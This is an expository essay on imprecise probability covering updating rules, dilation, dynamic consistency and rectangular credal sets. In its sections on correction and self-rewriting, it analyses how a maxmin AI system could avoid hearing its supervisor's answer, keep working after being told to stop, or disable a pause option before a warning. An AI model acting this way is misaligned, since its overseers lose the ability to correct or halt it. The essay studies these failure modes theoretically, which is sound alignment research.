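An imprecise hypothesis may leave a bit open, so that a 1 has a lower probability of zero and an upper probability of one. If the agent then observes *E*, the event that the bit is 1, the generalized Bayes equation has many solutions. The most cautious solution, the natural extension, leaves the agent knowing only that *E* occurred. The regular extension ignores the distributions that gave *E* probability zero and conditions the rest on *E*. Miranda and Montes (2013), in *Coherent updating of 2-monotone previsions*, recall that if *E* has positive upper probability, the coherent updates are those between these two extensions.

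They give an example with four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. An agent knows only that the state is *b* or *c*, and then learns that it is *a* or *b*. The regular extension makes the agent certain of *b*, the only state consistent with both facts. Under the natural extension, *b* can have any probability from 0 to 1.

The difference matters for the hypothesis that every other bit in a sequence is 0, with the remaining bits unconstrained. Under the natural extension, an agent would stop predicting the zeros as soon as it saw an unconstrained bit, because that observation alone doesn't imply that the next bit is 0. Under the regular extension, it would keep predicting them, since every distribution in the set gives the later zeros probability one. Agents with imprecise hypotheses therefore need something like the regular extension to learn anything from open-ended observations.

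### Three prisoners and three rules

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare the generalized Bayes rule with two rivals on an old puzzle. Three prisoners, A, B and C, are waiting for execution, and a random draw has already picked one of them for a pardon. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. The guard had no choice if C has the pardon, but could have named either B or C if A has it. Let *q* be the chance that the guard names B in that case. Then

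*probability that A lives, given that the guard names B = (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q)*

If the guard chooses by tossing a fair coin, *q* is 1/2 and A's chance of survival is still 1/3. But A knows nothing about the guard's habits, so the credal set has a distribution for every *q* from 0 to 1. Conditioning each of them gives chances of survival ranging from 0 to 1/2.

Dempster's rule, which Arthur Dempster proposed in the 1960s, uses a ratio of upper probabilities:

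*upper probability of H given E = upper probability of (H and E) / upper probability of E*

Let *H* be A's survival. The numerator is 1/3 and the denominator is 2/3, both reached when *q* = 1, so the upper probability is 1/2. The same calculation gives A's death an upper probability of 1/2, so A's chance of survival is exactly 1/2.

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1993 that, for a large class of maxmin agents, Dempster's rule amounts to updating by maximum likelihood. The agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability, and conditions each of them on that observation. Here it keeps *q* = 1. Pires explains that such an agent ranks acts after learning *E* as it would have ranked them beforehand if every act gave the best possible prize when *E* did not occur.

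The geometric rule, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed in 1977, uses lower probabilities instead:

*lower probability of H given E = lower probability of (H and E) / lower probability of E*

The lower probability that A lives and the guard names B is zero, because the guard might always name C when given a choice. The lower probability that A dies and the guard names B is 1/3, which is also the lower probability that the guard names B. A is therefore certain to die once the guard names B, as if *q* were 0.

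| Rule | A's chance before asking | If the guard names B | If the guard names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Dempster's rule and the geometric rule each rely on contradictory assumptions about what the guard does when A has the pardon. For Dempster's answer to be right whichever name A hears, the guard would have to always name B and also always name C. For the geometric answer to be right, the guard would have to never name either of them.

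If A treats these probabilities as prices, the contradiction costs A money. Suppose a bet pays 1 euro if A lives. Under Dempster's rule, A will sell the bet for 35 cents before asking and buy it back for 49 cents after hearing either name, at a certain loss of 14 cents. Under the geometric rule, A will buy the bet for 33 cents before asking and sell it for 1 cent after hearing either name, at a certain loss of 32 cents.

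The generalized Bayes rule can't lead to this kind of loss. Let *p* be the distribution in the credal set that gives *H* its lowest probability. The probability of *H* under *p* is an average of its conditional probabilities after each possible observation, so at least one conditional probability is no higher than the original. The lower probability of *H* therefore can't rise after every observation, and by a similar argument the upper probability can't fall after every observation. Gong and Meng note that Walley and others regarded the generalized Bayes rule as the only coherent one for this reason. Miranda and Montes set Dempster's rule aside because its conditional prices don't cohere with the original ones.

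The generalized Bayes rule avoids sure loss, but it is never more precise than the other two rules, since its interval always contains both of theirs. If an agent starts in complete ignorance about an event, so that its probability can be anything from 0 to 1, the rule leaves that interval unchanged after any observation with positive lower probability. Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, suggests that the rule might be too conservative, since it is hard to believe that observations can teach an agent nothing. An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid starting from complete ignorance by putting a prior over several narrower hypotheses.

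### How the guard chose the name

A learns from the guard's answer that B will die. If A conditions on this fact, A's chance of having the pardon is 1/2, the same as C's. De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, call this naive updating. The mistake is to condition on B's dying instead of on the guard's saying that B will die. Glenn Shafer pointed out in 1985 that a correct update needs a protocol, a description of what the agent could have learned in each state of the world.

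Naive updating is correct if the observation was equally likely in every state that allows it. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random". The guard must name B if C has the pardon, so the condition requires *q* = 1. If the guard had named C, the condition would require *q* = 0, so naive updating can't be right for both answers.

De Cooman and Zaffalon also give a medical example. A perfect test detects a disease that 1% of patients have, but one patient's result is missing. Naive updating leaves a 99% chance that the patient is healthy. But the patient is certainly ill if the clinic loses only positive results, and certainly healthy if it loses only negative ones. A doctor who knows nothing about how results go missing can only say that the chance of illness is between 0 and 1.

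Their theorem shows that naive updating is rarely safe. An agent that has a precise prior and knows nothing about how observations are selected can use it only if none of the states that could have produced the observation could have produced a different one.

Partial knowledge of the selection process can greatly reduce the number of cases an update must consider. Zaffalon and Miranda (2009), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, describe a diagnosis based on seven yes-or-no facts about a patient, five of which are missing. If the doctor assumes nothing about why they are missing, the diagnosis must allow for all 32 combinations of their values. If three of these are known to be missing at random, only the four combinations of the other two remain. Zaffalon and Miranda's rule uses ordinary conditioning for the facts missing at random and takes the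 lowest and highest probabilities over the possible values of the others.

A wide interval can still be enough for a decision. Suppose A can swap places with C after the guard names B, which is the Monty Hall problem in another form. C's chance of survival is 1/(1 + *q*), which is at least 1/2, while A's is at most 1/2. Gong and Meng therefore recommend the swap without reservation. De Cooman and Zaffalon are more cautious, because the two chances are equal if *q* = 1, so A has no strict preference under maximality. They all agree that the swap can't lower A's chance, and a maxmin agent would make it because it raises the worst case from 0 to 1/2. But if the guard could also have refused to answer, both chances would range from 0 to 1 and this argument for swapping would fail.

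### Dilation

Before A spoke to the guard, A's chance was exactly 1/3. Under the generalized Bayes rule, A knows in advance that it will become an interval from 0 to 1/2, whatever the guard says. This is an example of dilation. A set of possible observations dilates an event if, after each of them, the event's probability interval contains the original interval and is wider. Dilation is strict if the new interval always extends past both ends of the old one.

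A more extreme example uses two coins. One is fair. The other has an unknown chance *r* of landing heads, anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone tosses them independently and tells the agent only whether they match. The probability of a match is *r*/2 + (1 − *r*)/2, which is 1/2 for every *r*. By Bayes' rule,

*probability that the fair coin landed heads = r after a match, and 1 − r after a mismatch*

Since *r* can be anything, the probability that the fair coin landed heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever message the agent hears. Updating by maximum likelihood doesn't prevent this, because every distribution gave the message the same probability.

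Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, made the first systematic study of when this happens. They proved that if learning whether *E* occurred dilates *H*, at least one distribution in the credal set makes *H* and *E* independent. When the dilation is strict, *E* lowers the probability of *H* under some distribution in the set and raises it under another. As the mixture shifts gradually from the first distribution to the second, the correlation between *H* and *E* goes from negative to positive, so it is zero for some mixture. That mixture is in the credal set because the set is convex. The independent case is *q* = 1/2 for the prisoners and *r* = 1/2 for the coins.

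The existence of such a distribution doesn't guarantee dilation. But if all the distributions agree on the probability of *H*, as they do in both examples, strict dilation occurs whenever *E* is evidence for *H* under some distributions and evidence against it under others.

Dilation can also affect an agent that is only slightly unsure whether two events are connected. Suppose the agent uses the ε-contamination class with ε = 0.1 around a base prior for two independent tosses of a fair coin. Its probability of heads on the second toss is initially between 0.45 and 0.55. After it sees the first toss, that probability is between about 0.41 and 0.59, whether the first toss landed heads or tails. The range widens because the contaminating distribution could correlate the tosses positively or negatively.

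More data may not eliminate dilation. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997) showed in *Divisive conditioning* that dilation persists asymptotically in certain robust Bayesian models, and they worked out its rate.

Dempster's rule and the geometric rule can also dilate, though not usually together. Gong and Meng illustrate this with an imaginary election poll in which many people leave questions blank. The answers put a candidate's support between 30% and 70%. When the pollster learns a voter's party, whichever it is, the chance that the voter supports the candidate becomes:

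| Rule | Lowest | Highest | Change from 30–70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 17% | 83% | wider |
| Dempster | 29% | 71% | wider |
| Geometric | 33% | 67% | narrower |

They prove that, for a broad class of credal sets including this one, if learning whether *E* occurred dilates an event under Dempster's rule, it narrows the event's interval under the geometric rule, and vice versa. The coin example is outside that class.

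### Paying not to know

For an agent with a single probability distribution, free information can't reduce the expected payoff of a decision. I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result earlier. The proof compares two quantities:

*value without the news = the highest expected payoff of any one action*

*value with the news = the average, over possible observations, of the highest expected payoff given that observation*

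The agent could take the same action whatever it observes, so choosing the best action after each observation must do at least as well. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with this result.

Suppose a maxmin agent can pay 0.4 for a bet that pays 1 if the fair coin landed heads. Before it hears whether the coins match, the bet has an expected profit of 0.1 under every distribution, so the agent accepts. After either message, the probability of heads could be zero, so the lower expectation is −0.4 and the agent refuses. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the message.

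No single distribution in the credal set supports that choice. An agent certain that *r* = 0.7 would take the bet after a match, for an expected profit of 0.3, and refuse it after a mismatch. Its expected profit is 0.15 with the news and 0.10 without it, so it would pay up to 0.05 to hear the message. For any *r* between 0.4 and 0.6, the news has zero value. The maxmin agent avoids the news because it uses a different worst case after each message, *r* = 0 after a match and *r* = 1 after a mismatch, even though *r* can't be both.

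Gong and Meng describe this as a form of overfitting, since the distribution that sets the bound depends on the observation. The same thing happens with the prisoners. A's chance can reach 1/2 whether the guard names B or C, but no single value of *q* allows both. Two separate intervals leave out this constraint, so an agent that plans with them may guard against a combination that can't occur.

Dilation harms an agent only if the wider interval changes its decision. If *r* lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the probability of heads still dilates but never falls below 0.45, so the agent accepts the bet after either message and has no reason to pay to avoid the message. Under maximality or E-admissibility, the agent may accept or refuse the bet after full dilation, so these rules don't guarantee that free information is harmless either.

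An agent that commits to its plan before hearing the message would not pay to avoid hearing it. The infra-Bayesian update prevents the reversal by also counting, for each distribution, what the plan would earn after the other message.

### Is dilation a defect?

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation shows that something is wrong with imprecise belief. In one version of the argument, you have no idea whether some statement is true. Someone who knows writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. The coin lands with the statement facing up. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so heads has the same probability as the statement. But you knew that the coin was fair, and you seem to have learned nothing about how it landed. White thought it absurd that your probability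 for heads should spread out to cover everything from 0 to 1.

Keeping heads at 1/2 is harder to accept, because the statement must then have a probability of 1/2 too, whether it or its negation lands face up. You would therefore know before tossing the coin that the toss will take you from complete ignorance to a probability of exactly 1/2. If either result would justify 1/2, you could have adopted it without tossing the coin.

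*Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* (Caprio and Seidenfeld, 2023) describes the opposite of dilation, constriction: an event's interval becomes narrower after every possible observation. The generalized Bayes rule can't produce constriction when the credal set is closed, by the same averaging argument used against sure loss. The distribution that gives the event its lowest probability must give it an equal or lower probability after at least one observation.

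Caprio and Seidenfeld found an exception for sets that are not closed. Suppose an event's probability can be anything strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent will observe a whole number. The observation can be set up so that each number leads every distribution to the same posterior probability, a fraction strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then knows beforehand that its interval will shrink to a point, but it can't rule out any part of the interval, because the possible points come arbitrarily close to 0.4 and 0.6. Infra-Bayesians use closed credal sets, so the exception doesn't arise for a single event.

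James Joyce, another philosopher, defended dilation in 2011. Before the toss, your only evidence about the coin was that it was fair. Afterwards, you also have evidence linking the coin to a statement you know nothing about. You can't tell whether this makes heads more or less likely, so you would be claiming more than you know if you gave heads a probability of exactly 1/2. On this view, the wide interval is correct because your old evidence no longer settles how likely heads is.

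Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler argued that the most striking examples of dilation depend on confusion about independence. Dilation requires that the agent's evidence allow the observation and the event to be dependent. In the two-coin example, the tosses are independent of each other, but that doesn't make the message irrelevant to the fair coin. The fair coin lands heads and matches the other with probability *r*/2, whereas independence would require 1/4. The message is therefore irrelevant only if *r* = 1/2, and the agent doesn't know that it is.

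In *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, Nielsen and Stewart later showed that the general conditions Pedersen and Wheeler had proposed for dilation are false. The coin calculation doesn't depend on those conditions, so the reply to White still holds.

How bad dilation is also depends on what the interval represents. Gong and Meng observe that dilation is troubling if the interval estimates some true probability, since data ought to improve an estimate. If the endpoints are buying and selling prices, a wider interval only means that the agent declines more bets, which doesn't violate coherence. This is correct for each bet taken alone, but the agent that paid not to receive information also had coherent prices, and it gave up money that a better plan could have kept. Martin reports that specialists who commented on Gong and Meng's paper thought Walley's theory had settled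 most of the paper's puzzles, except possibly dilation.

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two ways to avoid the problem. An agent could change its updating rule, but the alternative rules for the prisoners led to sure loss. It could instead use only credal sets that don't dilate, but it would then have to claim to know how two events are related when it doesn't. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern suggested in 2004 that an agent should first work out whether updating on a particular observation helps. This can stop it from discarding a good bet, but the agent then sometimes acts as if it had not made the observation. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, add credal sets about credal sets, which they present only as the beginning of a solution.

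Gong and Meng also show that the right response to a message may depend on what it means. In their version of the coin example, which comes from the statistician Andrew Gelman, the unknown event is a fight between a boxer and a wrestler. A witness says that the coin landed heads exactly if the boxer won. If the witness happened to see both events, we learn nothing from the coin about who usually wins, and the dilated answer is reasonable. If the witness means that the coin decided the fight, the boxer's chance should be exactly 1/2, as Dempster's rule gives. An agent whose model can't distinguish these two meanings won't find the right answer by changing its updating rule.

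Joyce's side is more convincing about belief, because an agent that doesn't know which way a piece of evidence points has no good reason to keep its old precise probability. The generalized Bayes rule is harder to defend when it comes to action. A maxmin agent that uses it can prefer not to receive free information, even though an expected-utility maximizer with any one of the distributions the agent considers possible would choose to receive it.

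### What this means for correction

Alignment theorists want agents to accept correction from people. For a maxmin agent, a correction is an observation, and it can have the same effect as the message about the coins.

Suppose an AI system can attempt a task that succeeds half the time, gaining 0.6 if it succeeds and losing 0.4 if it fails. Its supervisor says "go ahead" half the time and "stop" half the time, and the system has no idea how these answers relate to success. After either answer, the chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1, so the system declines the task, even if the supervisor has approved it. Without an answer, it would attempt the task, for an expected gain of 0.1. It therefore has a reason to avoid asking, to act before the answer arrives, or to give up as much as 0.1 to keep the supervisor silent.

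The system and the supervisor both want the task to succeed, but the system prefers not to hear the supervisor's answer because it doesn't know how reliable the supervisor's answers are. If it knew only that they were no worse than chance, it would go ahead after approval and stop after an objection. Its lower expectation of the gain, before hearing the answer, would then be 0.05, and it would still give up 0.05 to avoid the answer. The preference disappears if the system knows that the supervisor is right at least 60% of the time. At 80%, it would give up as much as 0.1 to hear the answer.

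Planning ahead removes the system's reason to avoid the supervisor's answer but does not make the system obey it. If the system knows only that the supervisor is no worse than chance, its best plan by the maxmin rule is to carry out the task whatever the supervisor says, so being told to stop does not change what it does. This plan guarantees an expected gain of 0.1, compared with 0.05 for following the answers.

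## Dynamic consistency and what must be given up for it

Planning ahead protects an agent from the losses dilation can cause only if the agent still follows its plan after the observation. Decision theorists call an agent dynamically consistent if, after any observation, it still wants to carry out the plan that was best beforehand. They call it consequentialist if its choice after an observation depends only on what can still happen, and not on what it would have earned after a different observation. A Bayesian with a single probability distribution has both properties, but a maxmin agent usually has to give up one.

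### An urn with a message halfway

Ellsberg's urn, now with black in place of blue, holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives a dollar. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black and receives a dollar if the bet is correct. The chance of black, *b*, can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of yellow is 2/3 − *b*.

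Before the draw, planning to bet on black amounts to Ellsberg's bet on "black or yellow", which has a lower expectation of 2/3. Planning to bet on red amounts to the bet on "red or yellow", which has a lower expectation of 1/3. A maxmin agent therefore plans to bet on black.

The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow and conditions every distribution in its credal set on this. The chance of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + *b*), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The agent now prefers red.

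| Bet | Lower expectation before the draw | Lower expectation after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the urn has few black balls, it must have many yellow ones, so the dollar for yellow makes up for the weak bet on black. After the message, the agent considers only the two remaining colours and ignores this compensation. An agent with a single value of *b* never reverses its preference this way, because it prefers black exactly when *b* is above 1/3, both before and after the message.

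An agent that doesn't foresee its own reversal can end up with less money whatever happens, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*. Suppose someone offers the agent a free ticket that pays a dollar on red or yellow. For one cent, it can instead wait for the message and choose its own bet. It pays the cent because it plans to bet on black. But then it bets on red, so whatever the colour, it ends up with one cent less than the free ticket would have given it.

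### Why one property has to go

Suppose two plans have the same payoff if some event *E* does not occur. A dynamically consistent agent ranks them the same way before and after it learns that *E* occurred. If the agent also satisfies consequentialism, its later ranking does not depend on what the payoff would have been without *E*. Changing that common payoff therefore can't change the earlier ranking either. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.

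In the urn example, the principle requires an agent that prefers black to red when yellow pays a dollar to also prefer black when yellow pays nothing. The maxmin agent violates the principle because it prefers black in the first case and red in the second. *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Asano and Kojima, 2018) derives the contradiction using the same urn.

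If an agent has both properties for all events and satisfies the other standard axioms, it must maximise expected utility under a single distribution. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) credits versions of this result to Edi Karni and David Schmeidler and to Paolo Ghirardato. The result also assumes reduction, which means that the agent cares only about what it receives in each state and not about the order in which it learns things.

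Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, give up reduction instead, so their agent may value the same payoffs differently when only the order of events changes. For example, a fair coin hedges a bet on an urn of unknown composition if the toss comes after the draw, but not if it comes before. Giving up reduction lets the agent reason backwards from the end and ignore branches that can no longer occur, without ever wanting to commit itself in advance.

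### Rectangular credal sets

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider 2002, published 2003) keeps both properties by requiring the credal set to be rectangular. It fixes in advance what the agent will learn and in what order. The set is rectangular if it contains every combination of its members' one-step probabilities. For example, if the agent receives one message before the outcome, the set must contain every distribution that takes the message probabilities from one member and the outcome probabilities after each message from a possibly different member for each message.

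Their theorem concerns an agent that satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms after every observation and ignores branches that can no longer occur. Under some technical conditions, the agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its credal set is rectangular and it updates by conditioning every member of the set. It can then plan by backward induction, first finding the worst-case value after each observation and then the worst-case average of those values.

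The urn's credal set is not rectangular. The chance of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the chance of red given "not yellow". To make the set rectangular, one has to allow every product of the two:

*lowest chance of red = 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9*

*highest chance of red = 1 × 1 = 1*

The agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red, but its enlarged credal set puts the chance of red anywhere from 1/9 to 1. The 1/9 comes from combining an urn with no black balls and an urn with no yellow ones. Under the enlarged set, the plan to bet on black has a lower expectation of 0 instead of 2/3, while the plan to bet on red still has 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on red from the start and never changes its mind, but it gives up the better plan.

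The reversal doesn't depend on such extreme ignorance. Epstein and Schneider's version of the urn has between 15 and 45 balls of the colour that corresponds to black. The lower expectations are 2/3 for black and 1/2 for red before the enlargement, and 4/9 and 1/2 after it. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this example, but defend it for problems in which beliefs naturally concern one step at a time, such as a random walk whose chance of moving up always lies in the same interval. The imprecise hypothesis that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.9 at every flip, and may change between flips, is rectangular for the same reason.

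A prior over several such hypotheses generally destroys this property. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the hypothesis that the chance of heads always lies between 0.2 and 0.3 and the hypothesis that it always lies between 0.7 and 0.8. The highest probability of two heads in a row is (0.3² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.365. The highest probability of heads on the first flip is 0.55, and the highest probability of a second head after a first is 0.70. A rectangular set would have to allow their product, 0.385. But these two maxima can't occur together, because the first requires the chance of heads on the first flip to be 0.3 under the low hypothesis, and the second requires it to be 0.2. An agent that learns which imprecise hypothesis is true therefore can't count on rectangularity, even if each hypothesis is rectangular.

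Rectangularity also depends on what the agent will learn. The original credal set for the urn is rectangular if the agent first learns whether the ball is red, because the chance of red is exactly 1/3 and the remaining 2/3 can be divided in any way. Gul and Pesendorfer object that a theory that restricts the possible observations cannot analyse people who choose or influence what they find out. This limitation is serious for a learning agent, which has to decide which experiments to run.

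### The same condition in robust planning

Engineers use rectangularity to plan in Markov decision processes, environments where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, studied planners that know these probabilities only up to a set. They gave each combination of state and action its own set and let the worst case pick from each one independently. The best worst-case values then satisfy

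*value of a state = the maximum over actions of the minimum over that action's set of [reward + γ × expected value of the next state]*

where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. This is backward induction with a maxmin choice at each step. It works because any allowed probabilities in one state can go with any allowed probabilities in another, which is Epstein and Schneider's condition applied to states and actions. Without some such condition, finding the best policy is computationally intractable in general, as Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem later showed.

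The drawback is also the same as for the urn. Suppose a drone must fly out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. It completes the outward leg with probability θ and the return leg with probability 1 − θ, where θ is between 0.2 and 0.8. Its chance of completing both is θ(1 − θ), which is at least 0.16. A rectangular model gives each leg its own worst case, as if the wind reversed halfway, so the lower bound drops to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A planner using this model would then prefer another mission with a guaranteed 0.1 chance of success.

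Repeated visits to the same state are less of a problem. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that, over an infinite horizon with discounting, a worst case that may change at every visit is no worse than one that stays fixed. The losses occur because a rectangular model leaves out links between different states.

### Consistent planning

An agent can also keep its credal set, condition every member, and accept that it will change its mind. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz proposed that someone who expects to change their mind should choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. This is called consistent planning, and Siniscalchi's *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) applies it to sets of probabilities.

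Siniscalchi's main example adds a safe option to the urn. Before the draw, the agent can choose this option, which pays 50 cents if the ball is red or black and a dollar if it is yellow. Otherwise, it waits for the message and bets as before. The safe option has a lower expectation of 1/2, which occurs when there are no yellow balls. Waiting and then betting on black would have a lower expectation of 2/3, but the agent knows that after waiting it will bet on red, which lowers this to 1/3, so it takes the safe option.

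A consistent planner avoids paying a cent for a choice it will misuse, but it still guarantees itself 1/6 less than it could if it were able to commit to betting on black. It would give up any amount below 1/6 for a way to commit. Siniscalchi shows that an observer can detect this foresight from how an agent ranks whole decision problems, without asking what it expects to do. The agent is indifferent between a problem in which it can later choose either colour and one in which only red is available, but over both of these it strictly prefers a problem in which only black is available.

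People seem to behave more like consistent planners than like agents that keep to their plans. *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021) classified experimental subjects as resolute if they followed their original plan, sophisticated if they foresaw that they wouldn't, and naive if they didn't foresee it. The behavior of more than half of all subjects was inconsistent with Bayesian updating. Among those whose choices were sensitive to unknown probabilities, most were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute. In an earlier experiment by Adam Dominiak and colleagues, which Asano and Kojima cite, a significant majority also violated dynamic consistency rather than consequentialism. These findings describe human behavior and don't settle which property a designed agent should have.

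### Updating so that the plan survives

Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. Their agent uses Bayes' rule on only part of its credal set, and its original plan and options determine which part. The most cautious of their rules works as follows:

1. Find the best plan before the observation.
2. Find the distributions under which this plan does at least as well as every available alternative that pays the same if the observed event does not occur.
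3. Among those distributions, find the lowest expected payoff of the plan, given the observation.
4. Condition every distribution in the original set that gives the plan at least this much, and discard the others.

In the urn, the best plan is to bet on black, and the distributions that support it have *b* of at least 1/3. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it keeps only these distributions. They now put the chance of black at 1/2 or more, and the chance of red between 1/3 and 1/2, so the agent still prefers black. If yellow pays nothing, the best plan is to bet on red, and after learning the same thing, the agent's chance of red is between 1/2 and 1.

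Hanany and Klibanoff use an extra option to show that a single updated belief cannot always serve both cases, even though the value 1/2 belongs to both intervals. In the present urn, suppose the agent can also take 60 cents for certain once it hears "not yellow". This doesn't change the best plan in either case. But to keep the agent from taking the 60 cents, the updated chance of black must be at least 0.6 when yellow pays, and the updated chance of red must be at least 0.6 when it doesn't. No single belief meets both conditions, so an option that the agent never takes can affect which distributions it keeps.

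Their notion of consistency requires only that the plan that was best beforehand remain best after updating. They prove that no update rule can preserve the earlier ranking of all plans that agree outside the observed event if the agent remains a maxmin agent and ignores payoffs outside that event. Epstein and Schneider point out a similar limit in Hansen and Sargent's robust control models, where consistency holds only for comparisons with the plan chosen at the start.

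Mark Machina proposed a rule for gambles with known odds that preserves the whole ranking, and Machina and Schmeidler later adapted it to unknown odds. After *E*, the agent compares two continuations as it would have compared them beforehand if each came with the chosen plan's payoffs outside *E*. An agent that starts with a credal set and uses this rule generally stops being a maxmin agent, so a set of probabilities is no longer enough to describe its preferences. Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, instead want the agent to keep the same type of preferences throughout. They extend their approach to minimax regret and to variational preferences, which penalise distant distributions.

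### When nature makes its choice

In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2011), Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern explain the reversal as a confusion between two games. In both, the agent plays against a bookmaker who picks a distribution from the credal set to make the agent do as badly as possible. In the urn example, the agent's best bet is black if the bookmaker has to pick before the draw, but red if the bookmaker can wait until after the message "not yellow". An agent that plans for the first game and then conditions every distribution on the message has switched to the second. With a rectangular credal set, the two games lead to the same decisions.

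A practical test is whether the environment can respond to the message. Nobody can change the contents of a real urn after the draw, so the bet on black is right there. If an opponent sees the message and can still rearrange the contents, the updated agent's caution makes sense. An agent that doesn't know whether its environment can respond in this way should include that uncertainty in its hypotheses, since choosing an updating rule would otherwise mean assuming an answer.

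Grünwald and Halpern also ask whether an updated set is calibrated. When an agent reports the same interval for an event on many occasions, calibration requires the event's long-run frequency on those occasions to lie in that interval, whichever distribution in the original set is true. Conditioning every distribution always gives calibrated intervals, but they are sometimes wider than necessary. For example, when the agent hears only whether a fair coin matches a coin of unknown bias, it could ignore the message, keep reporting 1/2 for the fair coin, and still be calibrated.

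Hanany and Klibanoff's updated sets can fail the test. If the urn has no black balls, every ball that isn't yellow is red, but the agent that planned to bet on black reports a chance of red between 1/3 and 1/2. The sets are useful for carrying out a plan, but not as estimates of what is in the urn.

Walley's theory also doesn't force an agent to condition every distribution when it updates its beliefs over time. His conditional prices are for called-off bets that the agent accepts now, not for bets it will accept after the event. With a precise probability, conditioning is the only consistent rule. Marco Zaffalon and Enrique Miranda argue in *Probability and Time* (2013) that an imprecise agent must condition only if it commits to its future behaviour at the same time as it states its present beliefs. If it commits later, several future beliefs can be consistent with its present ones, and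 it may change its mind without exposing itself to a sure loss.

### Sunk costs and the case against ambiguity aversion

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that these difficulties discredit the preferences that cause them. Their best example concerns sunk costs. Suppose a winning bet on red or black pays 10 dollars, and the agent can pay 3 dollars in advance to receive 10 dollars on yellow as well. If it pays and plans to bet on black, it guarantees itself an expected 20/3 − 3, or about 3.67 dollars. If it doesn't pay, the best it can guarantee is 3.33, by betting on red. It therefore pays. If it then learns "not yellow", dynamic consistency requires it to bet on black as planned. A dynamically consistent agent that didn't pay, because the price was higher, bets on red after learning the same thing. The two agents have the same information and the same two bets available, and differ only in money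 already spent.

They also hold that a consistent planner's willingness to avoid information is irrational. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, proves that an agent always welcomes information if and only if it satisfies one half of dynamic consistency: whatever it would prefer after an observation, it already preferred before. In his reply to these critics, *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi argues that the planner weighs the value of information against the value of being able to commit, and that information would never hurt it if it could commit. He answers the objection about sunk costs by saying that giving up consequentialism means letting choices depend on the past. He is less comfortable with another consequence, that the same message about the same urn can leave an agent with different amounts of uncertainty in different decision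 problems.

The sunk-cost objection seems weaker than it first appears. The 3 dollars bought protection against an urn with few black balls, and this protection made the bet on black part of the best plan. The agent made no mistake if its plan is judged over both possible messages, but someone who saw only its last choice couldn't explain that choice.

Going back to a single probability also has a drawback. Unless *b* is exactly 1/3, a Bayesian bets on the same colour whether or not yellow pays, so it can't get both the guarantee of 1/3 when yellow pays nothing and the guarantee of 2/3 when yellow pays. At *b* = 1/3 it is indifferent between the colours and would get both guarantees only if it happened to break ties the right way. Someone confident about *b* can reasonably ignore these guarantees, but they matter more to an agent with no hypothesis it can trust about how the urn was filled.

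### Why an inconsistent agent may rewrite itself

Dynamic inconsistency gives an agent a reason to interfere with its own future decisions. In the urn without the safe option, a consistent planner would pay up to 33 cents beforehand to stop itself from betting on red. An AI system that can change its own code or delegate tasks may have easier ways to do this. It could delete the option to bet on red, hand the decision to a program that always bets on black, or replace its updating rule.

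Hanany and Klibanoff observe that an agent choosing its updating rule in advance would want a dynamically consistent one, because no other rule does better by the agent's original standard. A developer who builds a maxmin agent that conditions every distribution therefore can't assume that the agent will keep doing so once it can modify itself.

Such self-binding could remove a choice that people rely on. Suppose "not yellow" is a warning from a supervisor, betting on red means pausing, and betting on black means carrying on. After the warning, the system would pause, as the supervisor wants. Before the warning, it would rather make sure that it carries on, so it has a reason to disable the pause while it still can. The system's goal is the same at both times, and the conflict comes only from how it handles uncertainty.

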